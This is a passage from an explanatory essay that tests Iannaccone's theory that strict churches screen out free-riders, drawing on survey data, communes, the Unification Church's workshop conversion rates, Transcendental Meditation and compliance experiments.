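where *R* is what the member contributes in time and money, *Q* is the quality of what the other members contribute, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much her own effort counts compared with theirs. The free-rider problem comes from *Q*. When a member raises her *R*, she raises everybody else's *Q*, but this adds nothing to her own *U*. She therefore gives less than would be best for the group as a whole.

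Strictness works through *S*, the secular satisfaction members get from the time and money they spend outside the group. A multiplier, *A*, sets how much satisfaction a given amount of time and money produces. Without any rules, *A* is 1. Rules that take away 30% of the value of outside activity lower it to 0.7. This directly makes every member worse off, but they can still be better off overall if *Q* rises enough.

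### A church with two kinds of member

A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Ten people live near a church, five committed and five uncommitted, and each has ten free hours a week. An hour spent outside the church is worth 1 point to anyone, so a person who stays away from the church gets 10 points. Committed members give the church four hours a week. Uncommitted members drop in now and then, but so briefly that their time counts as zero. For each hour that the church's members give on average, a committed member gets 2.25 points and an uncommitted one gets 0.5.

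If the church has no rules, all ten people join and give it an average of two hours each. A committed member gets 6 points from her six outside hours and 4.5 from the church, for a total of 10.5. An uncommitted member gets 10 points from outside and 1 from the church, for a total of 11. The committed members do all the church's work but gain only half as much from belonging as the others.

Suppose the church now requires a conspicuous style of dress that makes every outside hour worth 30% less. An uncommitted member would lose 3 points, because he spends all ten hours outside. Even if everyone around him gave four hours, he would have only 7 + 2 = 9 points. He would get 10 by leaving, so he leaves. Once all five uncommitted members have left, the average time given doubles to four hours. A committed member now gets 4.2 + 9 = 13.2 points. She loses 1.8 points a week because of the dress but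 is still 2.7 points better off than before.

| Value that the rule takes from each outside hour | Committed member's points | Uncommitted person's points if he belonged | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 11 | All ten |
| 30% | 13.2 | 9 | The five committed |
| 60% | 11.4 | 6 | The five committed |
| 90% | 9.6 | 3 | Nobody |

A rule that takes a little over 20% is enough to keep the uncommitted out. A stricter rule only takes points from people who would have stayed anyway, and above about 83% even they do better outside. The church's optimal strictness is therefore the lowest level that still keeps the uncommitted out. Because the example holds everyone's hours fixed, all of the gain comes from screening rather than substitution.

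The result also depends on members caring about the average contribution. The church collects the same twenty hours a week before and after the rule, and the average doubles only because half the members have left. If members cared about the total instead, they would gain nothing by throwing out the uncommitted. The average seems the right measure for hymn singing, where a bored neighbour dampens the mood, and the wrong one for a building fund, which loses nothing when someone attends without giving.

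### How strict is too strict

Kelley wrote "the stricter the stronger" and saw no limit to this effect. Iannaccone, however, thought that strictness brings diminishing returns and that a church that is too strict will drive everyone away, as in the bottom row of the table.

His original equations don't favor moderate churches by themselves. Makowsky points out that when all members are alike, their satisfaction falls and then rises as the required sacrifice increases, so the best church for them asks for either nothing or everything. Moderate churches should then hardly exist, but they dominate American religion. In a 2005 Baylor University survey, congregational activity took up an average of 3.56% of respondents' "full income", the most they could have earned with the time they had.

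In Makowsky's simulation, moderate churches emerge when people earn different wages. Low earners can offer a church their time, while high earners can offer money but strict rules burden them more, so a church that wants both adopts moderately strict rules. Carvalho describes related work with Mark Koyama, which found that a religious group does best to relax its rules where wages are high. They use this to explain why Jewish emancipation in the nineteenth century led to the liberal Reform movement in Germany and to stricter ultra-Orthodox communities in eastern Europe.

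Faith Communities Today, a survey of American congregations in 2000, allows a rough test. Someone at each congregation, usually the senior minister, reported how much it stressed abstaining from alcohol and premarital sex, and whether its number of regular adult participants had grown since 1995. The test uses data from about 9,400 liberal, moderate and conservative Protestant congregations. Among conservative congregations, those that put a lot of stress on avoiding alcohol had 73% higher odds of having grown by at least 5%. The odds were 55% higher among moderate congregations, and there was no difference among liberal ones.

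The Baylor survey suggests why the rule against alcohol made no difference to liberal congregations. Liberal Protestants' views on drinking were about the same as those of people with no religion, so a liberal church that preached against alcohol was asking for something its likely recruits didn't want. Liberal Protestants did disapprove of premarital sex more than the unaffiliated did, and liberal congregations that stressed the rule against it had 55% higher odds of growth.

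A rule that committed members already like is an ideal filter, because they give up almost nothing by following it and it still puts off everybody else. The results fit that idea well. They are weaker evidence for an optimal level of strictness, since the analysis only compared congregations that stressed a rule with those that didn't. Evidence for an optimum would be growth that rose and then fell as churches became stricter. The unwanted alcohol rule neither helped nor harmed the liberal congregations measurably.

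### What members of strict churches give

If strict rules keep free-riders out, members of strict groups should give more on average, and fewer of them should give next to nothing. *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (McBride, 2014) illustrates both predictions with 1987 to 1989 data from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults.

| | Strict denominations | Other Protestant denominations |
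|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 581 | 560 |
| Average gift per year | $839 | $473 |
| Average share of income given | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Skewness of gifts in dollars | 4.76 | 5.96 |
| Skewness of share of income given | 3.29 | 13.84 |

Skewness measures how lopsided a set of numbers is. It is zero if the numbers are symmetrical and large if a few people give far more than everyone else. Both predictions hold, but the first depends a good deal on the Mormons, who gave 6.2% of their income. Without them, the strict average drops to about 2.9%. Two other strict denominations gave only 1.5% (Missouri Lutherans) and 2.0% (Jehovah's Witnesses), although the Witnesses also spend a great deal of time preaching door to door.

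The large gap in the bottom row may come from one or two people. The survey had only 76 Episcopalians, and the skewness of their giving was 7.94. The maximum for a group of that size is about 8.5, which happens when one person gives far more than the others and the others all give the same. Somebody in that group evidently reported giving a far larger share of their income than the rest, which would also have raised the skewness for all 560 people in the right-hand column. In dollars, the difference between the columns is modest. McBride cites other researchers who found higher and more even giving in strict churches, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on this one sample.

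Members of strict churches also gave their church higher grades for meeting their spiritual needs, an average of 3.19 against 2.82 elsewhere, on a scale where an A is 4 and a B is 3. Iannaccone would predict this, but people who can't stand a strict church tend to leave it, so surveys of its members miss them. McBride himself thinks the filter is only part of the explanation, because even strict churches keep some free-riders in the hope that they will contribute later.

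### Whether strictness is the cause

The sociologist Gerald Marwell titled his 1996 comment on Iannaccone's paper "We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why". Both doubts are well founded. A church that tells its members to give a tenth of their income will probably collect more from each of them than one that lets them decide how much to give. This shows that the church is demanding, but whether it is also strong depends on what strength means. A small church can easily have less money than a large one even if each of its members gives more.

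It is also uncertain why members of strict churches are generous. Perhaps people who like strictness, or like belonging to a group that stands apart, also happen to be generous. Strict churches would then have generous members even if their demands had not deterred any free-riders.

Iannaccone replied to Marwell in the same journal, but a later experiment addresses this possibility more directly. In *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs*, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2010) removed religion from the situation. They put anonymous players into groups of four and gave each player ten tokens. A player earned one experimental dollar for each token she kept, while each token she gave to the group earned all four members 0.40 each. If all four gave everything, each would earn 16 dollars instead of the 10 they would earn by giving nothing, but each player always does better by keeping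 her own tokens.

In the other version of the game, players could choose to make their kept tokens worth 5% to 45% less, with the lost value going to nobody. The experimenters grouped players with similar choices and applied each group's average choice to all its members. Even at 45%, a kept token was worth 0.55 to its owner and a donated one only 0.40, so a purely selfish player should have chosen the smallest loss and donated nothing.

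Players who were more inclined to cooperate chose the costlier groups and gave more after joining. They also earned somewhat more on average, but ran a greater risk of losing out. Since the game had no doctrine and no group identity, a taste for religious strictness can't explain the result. A free-rider could still have earned 17.5 dollars by joining three people who gave everything in the strictest possible group and keeping all his own tokens. The filter therefore works on people who are put off by the cost, and much less well on anyone determined to exploit the group.

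### Communes with costly rules

Communes are a harder test, because their members share the work and a commune full of free-riders won't last. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) compared the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members with how long each commune survived. Religious communes with more demanding requirements lasted longer, but among secular communes demanding requirements made no clear difference.

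Iannaccone's model doesn't predict that split. Secular communes have free-riders too, and a ban on meat or alcohol should deter them just as well. Perhaps people accept a pointless rule more readily when they think God wants it, in which case such rules work only when a belief supports them. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a commune that lasts fifty years has more time to add rules than one that fails after two.

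*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2019) studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on their survival. Unlike most earlier work, it controlled for several other factors at once. Survival depended on how many people lived in the commune, whether it owned its land and how old it already was. The study tested religion, not costly rules, so it doesn't refute the idea that strictness helps, but it does make the simple contrast between long-lived religious communes and short-lived secular ones less impressive.

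### Growth from births

The most damaging finding for Kelley's original claim is about where conservative churches' growth came from. *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (Hout, Greeley and Wilde, 2001) starts with the decline of the "mainline" denominations, mostly the Methodists, Lutherans, Presbyterians and Episcopalians, whose share of American Protestants aged 25 to 74 fell from 57% to 47% between 1973 and 1998. Nearly everyone who had written about this decline, Kelley included, had tried to explain why people were leaving mainline churches for conservative ones.

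Hout and his colleagues used the General Social Survey to estimate how many children the women of each tradition had, when they had them, and how often people changed churches. They built a model from these estimates to project the mainline share for people born in each year from 1903 to 1973. With all these factors included, the model reproduced the actual decline almost perfectly. They then varied one factor at a time and held the others constant.

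| What the model allowed to vary | Share of the mainline decline it reproduced |
|---|---|
| Birth rates and the timing of births | 76% |
| Switching from mainline to conservative churches | 4% |
| Switching from conservative to mainline churches | 36% |
| All switching, conversion and loss of religion together | 43% |

Early in the twentieth century, women in conservative denominations had about one more child than mainline women. For women born in 1951, the gap had shrunk to about 0.15 of a child. Roughly 13% of people raised in mainline churches moved to conservative ones throughout this period, so conservative churches were no better at winning mainline converts in the 1990s than they had been decades before. Their higher birth rate was probably temporary. *Are the faithful becoming less fruitful?* (2019), which uses the same survey up to 2016, describes a decline in conservative Protestant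 fertility.

The 36% is more favourable to strict churches because it means they were losing fewer people. Among those raised in conservative churches who had more education than their parents, the share who moved to a mainline church fell from 27% to 11%. Hout and his colleagues think people used to change church to match their new social position and no longer felt the need to. Another possible explanation is that strict churches became better at keeping their members over the century, but Iannaccone's theory doesn't explain why they would have.

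None of this refutes the idea that demands filter recruits, because Iannaccone's main claim was about how much members contribute, not how fast churches grow. But growth is poor evidence for the filter, since a child born into a church never had to decide whether to accept its demands in order to join. The useful evidence about recruitment concerns adults who could have joined and didn't.

### Low conversion rates as the filter at work

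In the worked example, the same ten people join at a rate of 100%, 50% or 0%, depending only on the rule, and none of them becomes harder to persuade. The five who leave did not disagree with the church's teaching, and they liked its services enough to drop in when it was free. In the threshold model, the church has deliberately raised *d*.

Doctrine complicates this, and Iannaccone mostly leaves it out. The economist Bryan Caplan complains in *The Debate* that Iannaccone has a theory of why people join groups of any kind, including fraternities and chess clubs, but no theory of religion. Barker's workshop guests, after all, had spent two days listening to theology. Carvalho suggests that strange beliefs can sort people as strange clothes do, because some people find such beliefs much easier to entertain than others do. On that account, the group's filter screened out a guest who couldn't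 take Moon's scripture seriously and went home. That guest had also resisted persuasion, so in such cases the two explanations describe the same event.

The selection explanation is strongest for guests who had no great objection to the doctrine but wanted less involvement. *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008), a post on a sociology blog, quotes Iannaccone's remark that potential members of strict groups must take part fully or not at all. Most people, given the choice, take part only a little. In the Baylor survey, three-quarters of respondents devoted no more than about 5% of their full income to their congregations, while the Unification Church asked its full-time members for nearly all of theirs. A guest who liked the singing and the free meals, and would happily have come back once a month, was no use to a movement that depended on sixteen-hour days of street selling. If the church's demands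 were there to keep such people out, then a workshop that sent nine in ten of its guests home was working as it should.

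## Whether strictness explains low conversion rates

The Unification Church recruited in ways that would be strange for a group that wanted only people who would give it everything. It invited thousands to public rallies and residential seminars, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Members spent long hours approaching strangers in the street, and hosts concealed some of the demands that were supposed to put off half-hearted guests.

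A group can be called selective because it refuses people who want to join, because it makes heavy demands in order to keep some people out, or because demands it makes for other reasons happen to deter people. Any of these would lower its conversion rate. But a group that deliberately keeps people out could choose to admit more of them, whereas a group whose demands follow from its beliefs or finances may badly want more members and be unable to get them.

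### What the theory predicts about recruitment

Iannaccone built his theory to explain why demanding churches were strong. It predicts that a strict rule will deter people who would contribute little, but not how common such people are. In the example of the ten neighbours, five were committed, so the dress rule admitted half of them. It would have admitted 90% if nine had been committed and 20% if two had. The theory is therefore compatible with almost any conversion rate. Chen, McBride and Short (2019), in *Dynamics of Religious Group Growth and Survival*, even cite it as part of the reason strict churches have grown faster than lenient ones.

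Iannaccone, the economist who devised the screening theory, did not use it to explain the Unification Church's conversion rate, the most famous low rate in the field. In his 2006 article, he writes that the new movements "employed conventional methods and enjoyed very limited success". He attributes the successes to friendship and family ties, and treats the loss of nearly all centre visitors as a failure that kept the American church small. He discusses screening only later in the article, to explain why sects are good at getting their members to cooperate. He was arguing against brainwashing, and the low conversion rate supported that argument, so the omission shouldn't be given too much weight.

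### Whether the church turned people away

There is little evidence that the Unification Church refused applicants. Barker (1978), in *Living the Divine Principle*, reports that the British church had no full-time members under 18 except the children of members, which suggests an age limit. In the 1970s the church was much choosier about marriage than about membership. The mass weddings, or Blessings, were at first only for members who had fulfilled certain conditions, and most waited several years. By the 1990s the church had relaxed this so far that it invited Barker and her husband, who were not members, to take part.

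The counts of workshop guests don't show how many the church turned away. In 1987 the American Psychological Association and a group of scholars that included Barker filed a brief in the Molko case that quotes both her figures and Galanter's. (The association soon withdrew its signature, on what it later called procedural grounds.) The figures classify guests only by whether they joined and how long they stayed, so anyone the church sent home would count as not joining. The church may have sent some guests home, but to explain even half of the non-joining in London, it would have had to do so with about 450 of every thousand. Barker could hardly have missed dismissals on that scale, since she visited or stayed in most of the main British centres and attended several workshops.

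One of her findings does look a little like refusal by the church. The brief quotes her observation that the guests who seemed most vulnerable to persuasion did not join. The church may have turned unstable people away, or they may have found a weekend of constant company unbearable and left.

In one survey of former members of many groups, 9% had been ejected. Ejection can't explain why guests don't join, and it explains very little of the later loss of members. About 6% of the London workshop guests joined and then left within two years. If the church had ejected 9% of those who left, that would be roughly one guest in 200.

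The church also had room for more members. It had about three dozen centres in Britain for about 200 resident members. The London headquarters and a farm in Wiltshire could each take about 40 people, or more if necessary, and several of the smallest centres had only one occupant.

### When organisations want very few people

Iannaccone's article is mainly about suicide attackers, and he argues that the groups, not the recruits, keep their numbers low. He thinks that people willing to die are fairly easy to find, though most people assume otherwise, and that very few organisations want them. He points out that armies routinely get ordinary people to risk death, mostly through loyalty to comrades and a sense of honour. From 1983 to 2002 there were only about 250 suicide killers in the world, while many thousands of people took part in other kinds of terrorism.

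He gives several reasons why so few organisations enter this business. Even people who approve of an attack have no reason to pay for it, since they get the result either way. An organisation that buys explosives or hires outsiders risks exposure, and one unreliable recruit can send everyone to prison. He therefore expects groups to recruit more selectively as the sacrifice required of members grows, and to prefer stable, educated people to desperate ones.

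Iannaccone's main example is American opposition to abortion. Many millions of Americans regard abortion as murder, and tens of thousands give much of their time and money to opposing it. He infers that the pool of potential attackers is vast. He says this pool stays unused because no Christian organisation recruits or trains attackers, and that any church that did so would lose its reputation, members and funds, and face prosecution.

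The economist Bryan Caplan, replying on Econlib in 2005 to an early version of the article, did not believe this vast pool existed. He argued that for every person willing to die for the cause, there must be at least a hundred who would join a church that praised such attacks, and some ambitious preacher would surely be glad to lead them. If nobody can fill even one small church that praises the attacks, he reasoned, hardly anyone can be willing to die for the cause.

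Caplan's ratio of a hundred to one is a guess, but his objection is good. Organisations consist of people, so a shortage of willing people would also produce a shortage of organisations. The figure of 250 attackers can't separate the two explanations, for much the same reason that a single conversion rate can't separate resistance to persuasion from reluctance to meet a group's demands. A count of the volunteers whom the organisations turned down would be better evidence.

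Even if Iannaccone is right about attackers, his argument doesn't apply to the Unification Church. A terrorist cell needs only a few people, and an unreliable one can do it serious harm. The church had spare beds, so housing and feeding a new member who sold few flowers was little burden.

### Costs that served other purposes

Members explained the church's demands through their religious beliefs, not as a way of keeping people out. They believed that God's kingdom on earth was close but that people still had to work for it. Barker found that this made every second seem crucial and a holiday seem a waste of time, and that members often told each other the hardship would not last long. They also believed in "indemnity", the idea that enduring hardship now makes up for past wrongs, including other people's, so they saw fasting or doing an unpleasant job as helping to restore the world.

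Iannaccone's theory doesn't require a founder who worries about free-riders. Strict rules might survive because groups that have them outlast groups that don't, whatever anyone in the group believes about them. But the demands he found puzzling were those that produce nothing, such as wearing side curls. Sixteen hours a day of street selling brings in money, so a church that lives on its members' labour would have an obvious reason to ask for a lot of it even if free-riders did not exist.

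The way the church recruited is also evidence against deliberate exclusion. A demanding rule can deter only people who know about it. A group that wanted to use its demands to screen recruits would announce them on the first evening, as a monastery does, and would not leave guests unsure whose church they were visiting.

The British church also had what Barker calls Associate Members, who accepted the theology and declared their sympathy but did not live in a centre. A strict group is supposed to forbid this kind of half-membership. The church may have had no reason to exclude associates, since people living at home ate none of its food and did not dampen anyone's enthusiasm. In that case, it could also have kept workshop guests who liked the doctrine but disliked the hours, by making them associates. Barker mentions only "several" associates, compared with about 300 full members. If the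 workshops had convinced large numbers of people who then rejected the demands of full membership, one would expect more associates, unless the church seldom mentioned the option.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell which demands are burdens. The arranged marriages shocked the public more than anything else the church did, and they surprised Barker too. After talking to members, she concluded that the Blessing was one of the church's main attractions, and some told her it was why they had joined. Many had worried about choosing the wrong partner and were very relieved to leave the choice to God. The same demand must have repelled some guests and attracted others.

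None of this means that the costs failed to deter people. Costs can keep a group small when nobody intends them to, and the model in *Dynamics of Religious Group Growth and Survival* shows how. Each person has one unit of time, and the group requires a share λ of it. When everyone gives that share, each member gets √λ from the group and keeps 1 − λ for outside life, where a unit of time is worth *r* to her. Joining beats staying out if

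√λ + *r*(1 − λ) > *r*

which simplifies to *r* < 1/√λ. A group that asks for a quarter of people's time therefore suits anyone whose *r* is below 2. A group that asks for all of it suits only those whose *r* is below 1. If outside time is worth about 1.5 to most people, the moderate group can recruit nearly everybody and the total one hardly anybody, although they produce their benefits in exactly the same way.

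The people who joined the Unification Church fit this explanation. Iannaccone notes that the typical converts were single and not yet established in a career, so they had less to give up than their families' incomes would suggest. A successful advertising executive, Barker's example of a very unlikely recruit, had much more to lose, but he might also have been harder to convince.

### Why strict churches court people who give little

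Strict churches seek out free-riders, which is odd if free-riders do so much damage. McBride points out that a Mormon bishop who knows that someone contributes little will still send that person visitors, friendship and practical help, all of which take up other members' time and which the church could easily withhold. Jehovah's Witnesses have nearly 8 million members who preach each month, and a similar number of people attend their meetings without preaching. Some of those who don't preach must be children or curious visitors, but the Witnesses evidently don't exclude people who only listen.

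McBride's explanation is that churches have to turn newcomers into contributors. A newcomer doesn't know the hymns, the doctrines or the people, so she gets little from a service and has little reason to contribute. As she attends, she builds up what economists call religious capital, meaning the knowledge, habits and friendships that tie her to that church. The services become worth more to her, and eventually she is willing to contribute.

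A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows what the church gains by waiting. Suppose a church has ten newcomers and ten established members. Each person gets *k* points multiplied by the share of the group that contributes, and anyone who contributes loses 1 point. Here *k* is the person's religious capital, which is 8 for a newcomer and 24 for an established member. One person's contribution raises the share by a twentieth, so contributing is worthwhile only for someone whose *k* is at least 20. The established members therefore contribute and the newcomers don't. With half the group contributing, each newcomer gets 8 × ½ = 4 points and each established member gets 24 × ½ − 1 = 11.

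If the church expelled the newcomers, everyone left would be a contributor, and each established member would get 24 − 1 = 23 points, more than twice what they get now. But in McBride's model people live for two periods and gain capital only by attending in the first, so a church that admits no newcomers in one period has no members with a *k* of 24 in the next, and it collapses.

Newcomers are thus a risky investment, because some will never contribute. McBride sees strict rules as a way to improve the odds, since someone who expects to become devoted will put up with them, while someone who only wants the company probably won't. The rules still act as a filter, as in Iannaccone's account, but their purpose is now to keep out people who would *remain* free-riders, and the church has to let in many who are free-riding now.

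McBride predicts, however, that groups he calls ultra-strict, such as the Amish and Hasidic Jews, will put their effort into raising and keeping their own children, because they ask so much that almost no outsider joins. In Chen and colleagues' model, where people were born, died and moved between groups, very strict groups died out unless they had high birth rates and kept most of their young.

The Unification Church of the 1970s was as demanding as an ultra-strict group but recruited like a strict one. It could not yet sustain its membership through births, because members waited years for a Blessing, the church's marriage ceremony, and many couples then spent more years apart while they worked in different places. The Hare Krishna movement, which McBride's table classes as ultra-strict, also looked for converts in the street. Neither group followed the Amish strategy of relying on births.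 Both needed converts but demanded more than nearly all outsiders would give, so their strictness looks more like a handicap than a deliberate policy.

McBride's theory helps explain why the church kept inviting people to its workshops, but not why most of them went home. A church that thought commitment grew with exposure would have good reason to offer two days of free meals and constant attention. But in the simple version of his model, every newcomer who attends goes on to contribute, and very few people at the workshops did.

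### Filtering after people have come in

The best defence of the selectivity reading is consistent with most of this. A group can be easy to join but demand a lot of those who stay. Such a group has good reason to advertise, welcome everyone and say little about its demands at first, because the filtering happens later, as people discover what membership involves. On this account, the church could have been selective even though it recruited on the street, just as a university can advertise widely and still set hard exams.

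The stage at which people left can help show whether strictness explains low conversion rates. The table follows 100 of Galanter's American guests, using his figures for joining and the one-year figure in the 1987 brief.

| When they left | What the church was asking for by then | Guests who left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first weekend | Another week of lectures | 71 |
| Later, but before joining | A longer stay, then full-time membership | 20 |
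| In the first year of membership | The full way of life | 3 |
| Had not left after a year | The full way of life | 6 |

The people who moved in and then left are the strongest evidence for a late filter. Recruiters had persuaded them to join, and they left after learning what the daily routine was like. About 60% of the London joiners left within two years. Some may have left for reasons other than the hours. Barker says that some members stopped accepting the theology, and people who no longer believe in the mission have no reason to get up at dawn for it. But many of those who left might well have stayed in a church that required only Sunday attendance.

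This also means that strictness did a poor job of screening out uncommitted people before they joined. If foreseeing the group's demands had kept out everyone except the committed, most of those who joined should have stayed. Iannaccone lists a general pattern in which members can sacrifice a great deal and still have doubts and a high chance of leaving. We would expect this if people joined before they understood the demands, or before they knew themselves.

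### How much of the low rate strictness can claim

No one has shown that groups keep conversion rates low to any real extent by turning people away, and there is no good evidence that the Unification Church set its demands on members in order to exclude people. Demands that existed for other reasons are a much better explanation, and the workshop figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the effect they account for.

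Suppose strictness drove out everyone who left after moving in, and nobody else. Without it, the London church would have kept 10% of its weekend guests for two years instead of 4%, so strictness would be responsible for six of the 96 guests lost from every hundred. Suppose it also put off everyone who came back after the first weekend and then decided against joining. If London resembled Galanter's workshops, the church would have kept 29% without it, and strictness would be responsible for 25 of the 96.

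By this estimate, strictness plausibly accounts for between a sixteenth and a quarter of the people the church lost. Its effect looks larger as a ratio, since it would have cut the number of lasting members to between two-fifths and one-seventh of what it could have been. The true share could fall outside this range. Some people who left late had stopped believing or had never been convinced, which would lower strictness's share. Some who left on the first Sunday may have anticipated the strictness, which would raise it.

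Strictness can account for most of the loss only if it explains why those early leavers left. Some of them may have liked what they heard but been unable to spare another week, and others must have found the lectures absurd. The counts don't separate these two groups or record who would have come back for a single evening.

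## What happens when less is asked

In November 1997 the Unification Church invited married couples to renew their wedding vows at a one-day event in a Washington football stadium. They didn't have to join the church or believe in it. About 28,000 couples took part, according to a New York Times report, *Moon unites 28,000 couples at $70 each* (Love, 1997). The fee was $70, but organisers would accept as little as $10 to fill the seats, according to Religion News Service's *Moon's Unification Church has few members, lots of businesses* (1997). They had also hired Whitney Houston to sing afterwards for a reported $1 million, but she cancelled at the last minute.

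### The Blessing without the membership

Full-time members had once waited years for the Blessing, the rite these couples were receiving. Maass (1998), in *Moon at Twilight*, describes how much easier it had become to receive. Moon's followers were going around collecting couples' signatures on a pledge affirming their fidelity and their faith in God. Some members who had earned the Blessing when the requirements were harder were dismayed.

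The church claimed about 50,000 American members at the time, but current and former members told the Washington Post that the real number was closer to 3,000. J. Gordon Melton, a historian of religion, told Religion News Service (1997) that it was 3,000 to 5,000, down from a peak of about 7,000 two decades earlier.

The crowd is harder to count. The 28,000 couples would make 56,000 people, but church officials estimated attendance at 40,000. If we subtract 5,000 from the lower figure for the 2,500 newly matched couples, who were members, and another 5,000 in case every member in the country was there renewing vows, 30,000 outsiders remain. That is six times the highest independent estimate of the American membership. Some may have been members from abroad, and the church may have overstated the attendance, but neither possibility easily explains so large a difference.

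The worldwide totals are too unreliable to use. *Report from Korea* (1997), from the Family Federation, the organisation Moon was replacing the church with, claims more than 8 million couples by that summer. By the following September the claim had reached 120 million couples, which would be about one in every 25 people on Earth, a figure Maass calls unlikely.

Few of the stadium guests seem to have later joined. Melton said most new members were coming from the Korean-American community, and figures Barker obtained from a Unification conference put worship attendance in the United States and Canada at only 5,663 in January 2014. The church may not have tried very hard to convert the guests. *Unification Church sharing the blessing or phasing itself out?* (Cimino, 1997) reports that the church was playing down membership in favour of a broader movement.

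The guests had taken part without converting. Moon told the stadium crowd that he was completing the mission of Jesus, and the sociologist David Bromley told Love that, for members, Moon's marrying people who were already married was "absolutely cosmic in its implications". Many guests presumably thought they were at a pleasant event about marriage, but the church still got the participation it wanted from them.

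This doesn't show that the people who walked out of the workshops in the 1970s would have stayed if less had been asked of them. The stadium guests were mostly long-married couples from around Washington, and the church offered them a celebration of family life rather than a shorter version of the lectures. Nobody recorded how many couples turned the invitation down, so the 30,000 figure doesn't give an acceptance rate. If the organisers reached three million people, only 1% of them came.

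### Transcendental Meditation

Transcendental Meditation is the usual example of a new movement that asked for little. Its founder, the Indian monk Maharishi Mahesh Yogi, first visited the United States in 1959. A pupil paid a fee, brought fruit, flowers and a new handkerchief to a short ceremony, and received a mantra, a sound to repeat silently. After a few days of instruction, the pupil could go home and meditate for twenty minutes twice a day. The introductory lectures promised that this required no change of belief or lifestyle, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Transcendental Meditation Timeline*.

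Accounts of how many Americans took the course differ by a factor of two. The timeline puts the number at nearly one million, while Sawyer and Humes's *The Transcendental Meditation Movement* says that more than two million learned between 1968 and 1978. Figures from the time support the lower total. Christianity Today reported that TM had taught more than 700,000 Americans by 1976 and was adding 30,000 a month. By early 1977 the rate had fallen back to about 10,000 a month, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a simple mental technique*. Three more years at that rate would bring the total to a little over a million, and even 30,000 a month would leave it short of two million.

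About a million Americans took up TM, while the Unification Church peaked at perhaps 7,000 members. TM required less of people, but it also had more publicity. The Beatles practiced it, and the Unification Church had no follower as famous. *Science* published a paper on TM in 1970, and a television talk show later promoted it. TM's East Coast coordinator told the Dartmouth magazine that monthly enrollment depended on publicity. Between 1976 and 1977 the number of people starting the course fell by two-thirds, although the course required about as much as before, so a small demand did not guarantee a large response.

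A comparison within TM is more useful, because the founder, the name and the teaching stay the same. *The Development of the Transcendental Meditation Movement* (Woodrum, 1977), by a sociologist who took part for several years, separates "average meditators", who treated TM as a useful mental exercise, from an "inner movement" that believed in the Maharishi's plan to transform the world and did the underpaid work of spreading it. Sawyer and Humes put today's committed insiders at a few thousand at most. If there were 5,000 for every million people who had taken the course, they would make up 0.5%, about the same as the upper limit for the share of Unification centre visitors who were still in the movement two years later.

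In 1979 the Maharishi telephoned an assembly of nearly 3,000 advanced practitioners in Massachusetts and told them that the world was on the verge of destruction. He begged them to move to Fairfield, a small town in Iowa, and meditate together. More than 2,000 practitioners did so over the next months. But those who moved had already taken expensive advanced courses and travelled to a mass meditation. They were about one in 500 of everyone who had learned the technique.

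TM's casual majority also did less than the total suggests. Woodrum says an unknown number lost touch with the movement or stopped meditating altogether. Even so, they had paid, sat through the ceremony and gone home with a mantra, which was all the basic course required. Most were never asked to accept the Maharishi's philosophy, so we don't know whether they would have.

### Requests from ordinary people

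Experiments can hold the group and its reputation fixed. In the best-known study of small requests, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned 156 women in Palo Alto, California, in the 1960s. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of their 1966 paper, describes the large request, which was to let five or six men into the woman's home for two hours to count and classify her household products.

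| What happened three days earlier | Share who agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| No earlier call | 22% |
| The caller only described his organisation and a survey | 28% |
| The caller asked her to answer a few questions, but did not put them | 33% |
| The caller asked her to answer a few questions, and put them if she agreed | 53% |

More than a fifth of the women agreed to a stranger's request on the first call. Answering a few questions about soap beforehand raised that share by 31 percentage points. This increase is called the foot-in-the-door effect. The percentages are consistent with groups of 36 women, so from sampling error alone the true gain could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points.

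About a third of the women refused the soap questions, and none of them later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser still counted them. Leaving them out would have raised the 53% to about 79% and made the comparison with the 22% unfair, because only one of the two groups would have lost the people who refuse surveys. The workshop figures have this problem because the church never picked some guests at random and left them alone for comparison.

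In the second experiment, with 112 people, the large request was to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide most of the front of the house for a week or more. Fewer than 20% of people with no earlier request agreed. Among people whom a different researcher had asked two weeks earlier to display a three-inch safe-driving sign, 76% agreed. In the groups with other small requests, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, 47% agreed. A petition about scenery gives no new reason to care about road safety, so these people probably hadn't been persuaded by an argument.

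Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, write that nobody has since matched the original effect and that meta-analyses, which pool many studies, tend to find small ones. When they repeated the household experiment in 2003, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and over the following decade compliance fell. One possible reason is that letting in a team of unknown men sounds more dangerous than it did in 1966, so the request may have become a bigger one even though the wording was the same.

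People may also agree to something small because they have just refused something big. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. Among students who had first refused to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for two years, 50% agreed. A direct replication 45 years later, *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, found similar rates. As far as the counts show, though, the Unification Church's hosts mostly let people who had refused a large commitment go home.

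Vanessa Bohns, a social psychologist, has spent much of her career measuring how often strangers agree to requests. In experiments she published with Francis Flynn in 2008, students who needed five people to fill in a questionnaire had to ask between ten and eleven on average, though they had expected to ask about twenty. Students who pretended they couldn't find the campus gym approached only two or three people before one walked them there. By 2016 the participants in her studies had made requests of more than 14,000 strangers, and had underestimated compliance by 48% on average.

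People also say yes to mildly wrong requests. In a study reported in 2014, Bohns, Mahdi Roghanizad and Amy Xu had 25 students ask just over a hundred strangers to write "pickle" in pen in a library book, supposedly as part of a prank. The students expected a little over a quarter to agree, and at least half did. Many objected first or worried aloud about getting into trouble, so they clearly hadn't been persuaded that writing in library books was acceptable. Bohns's explanation is that it's awkward to refuse someone in person, and that the person asking tends to forget this.

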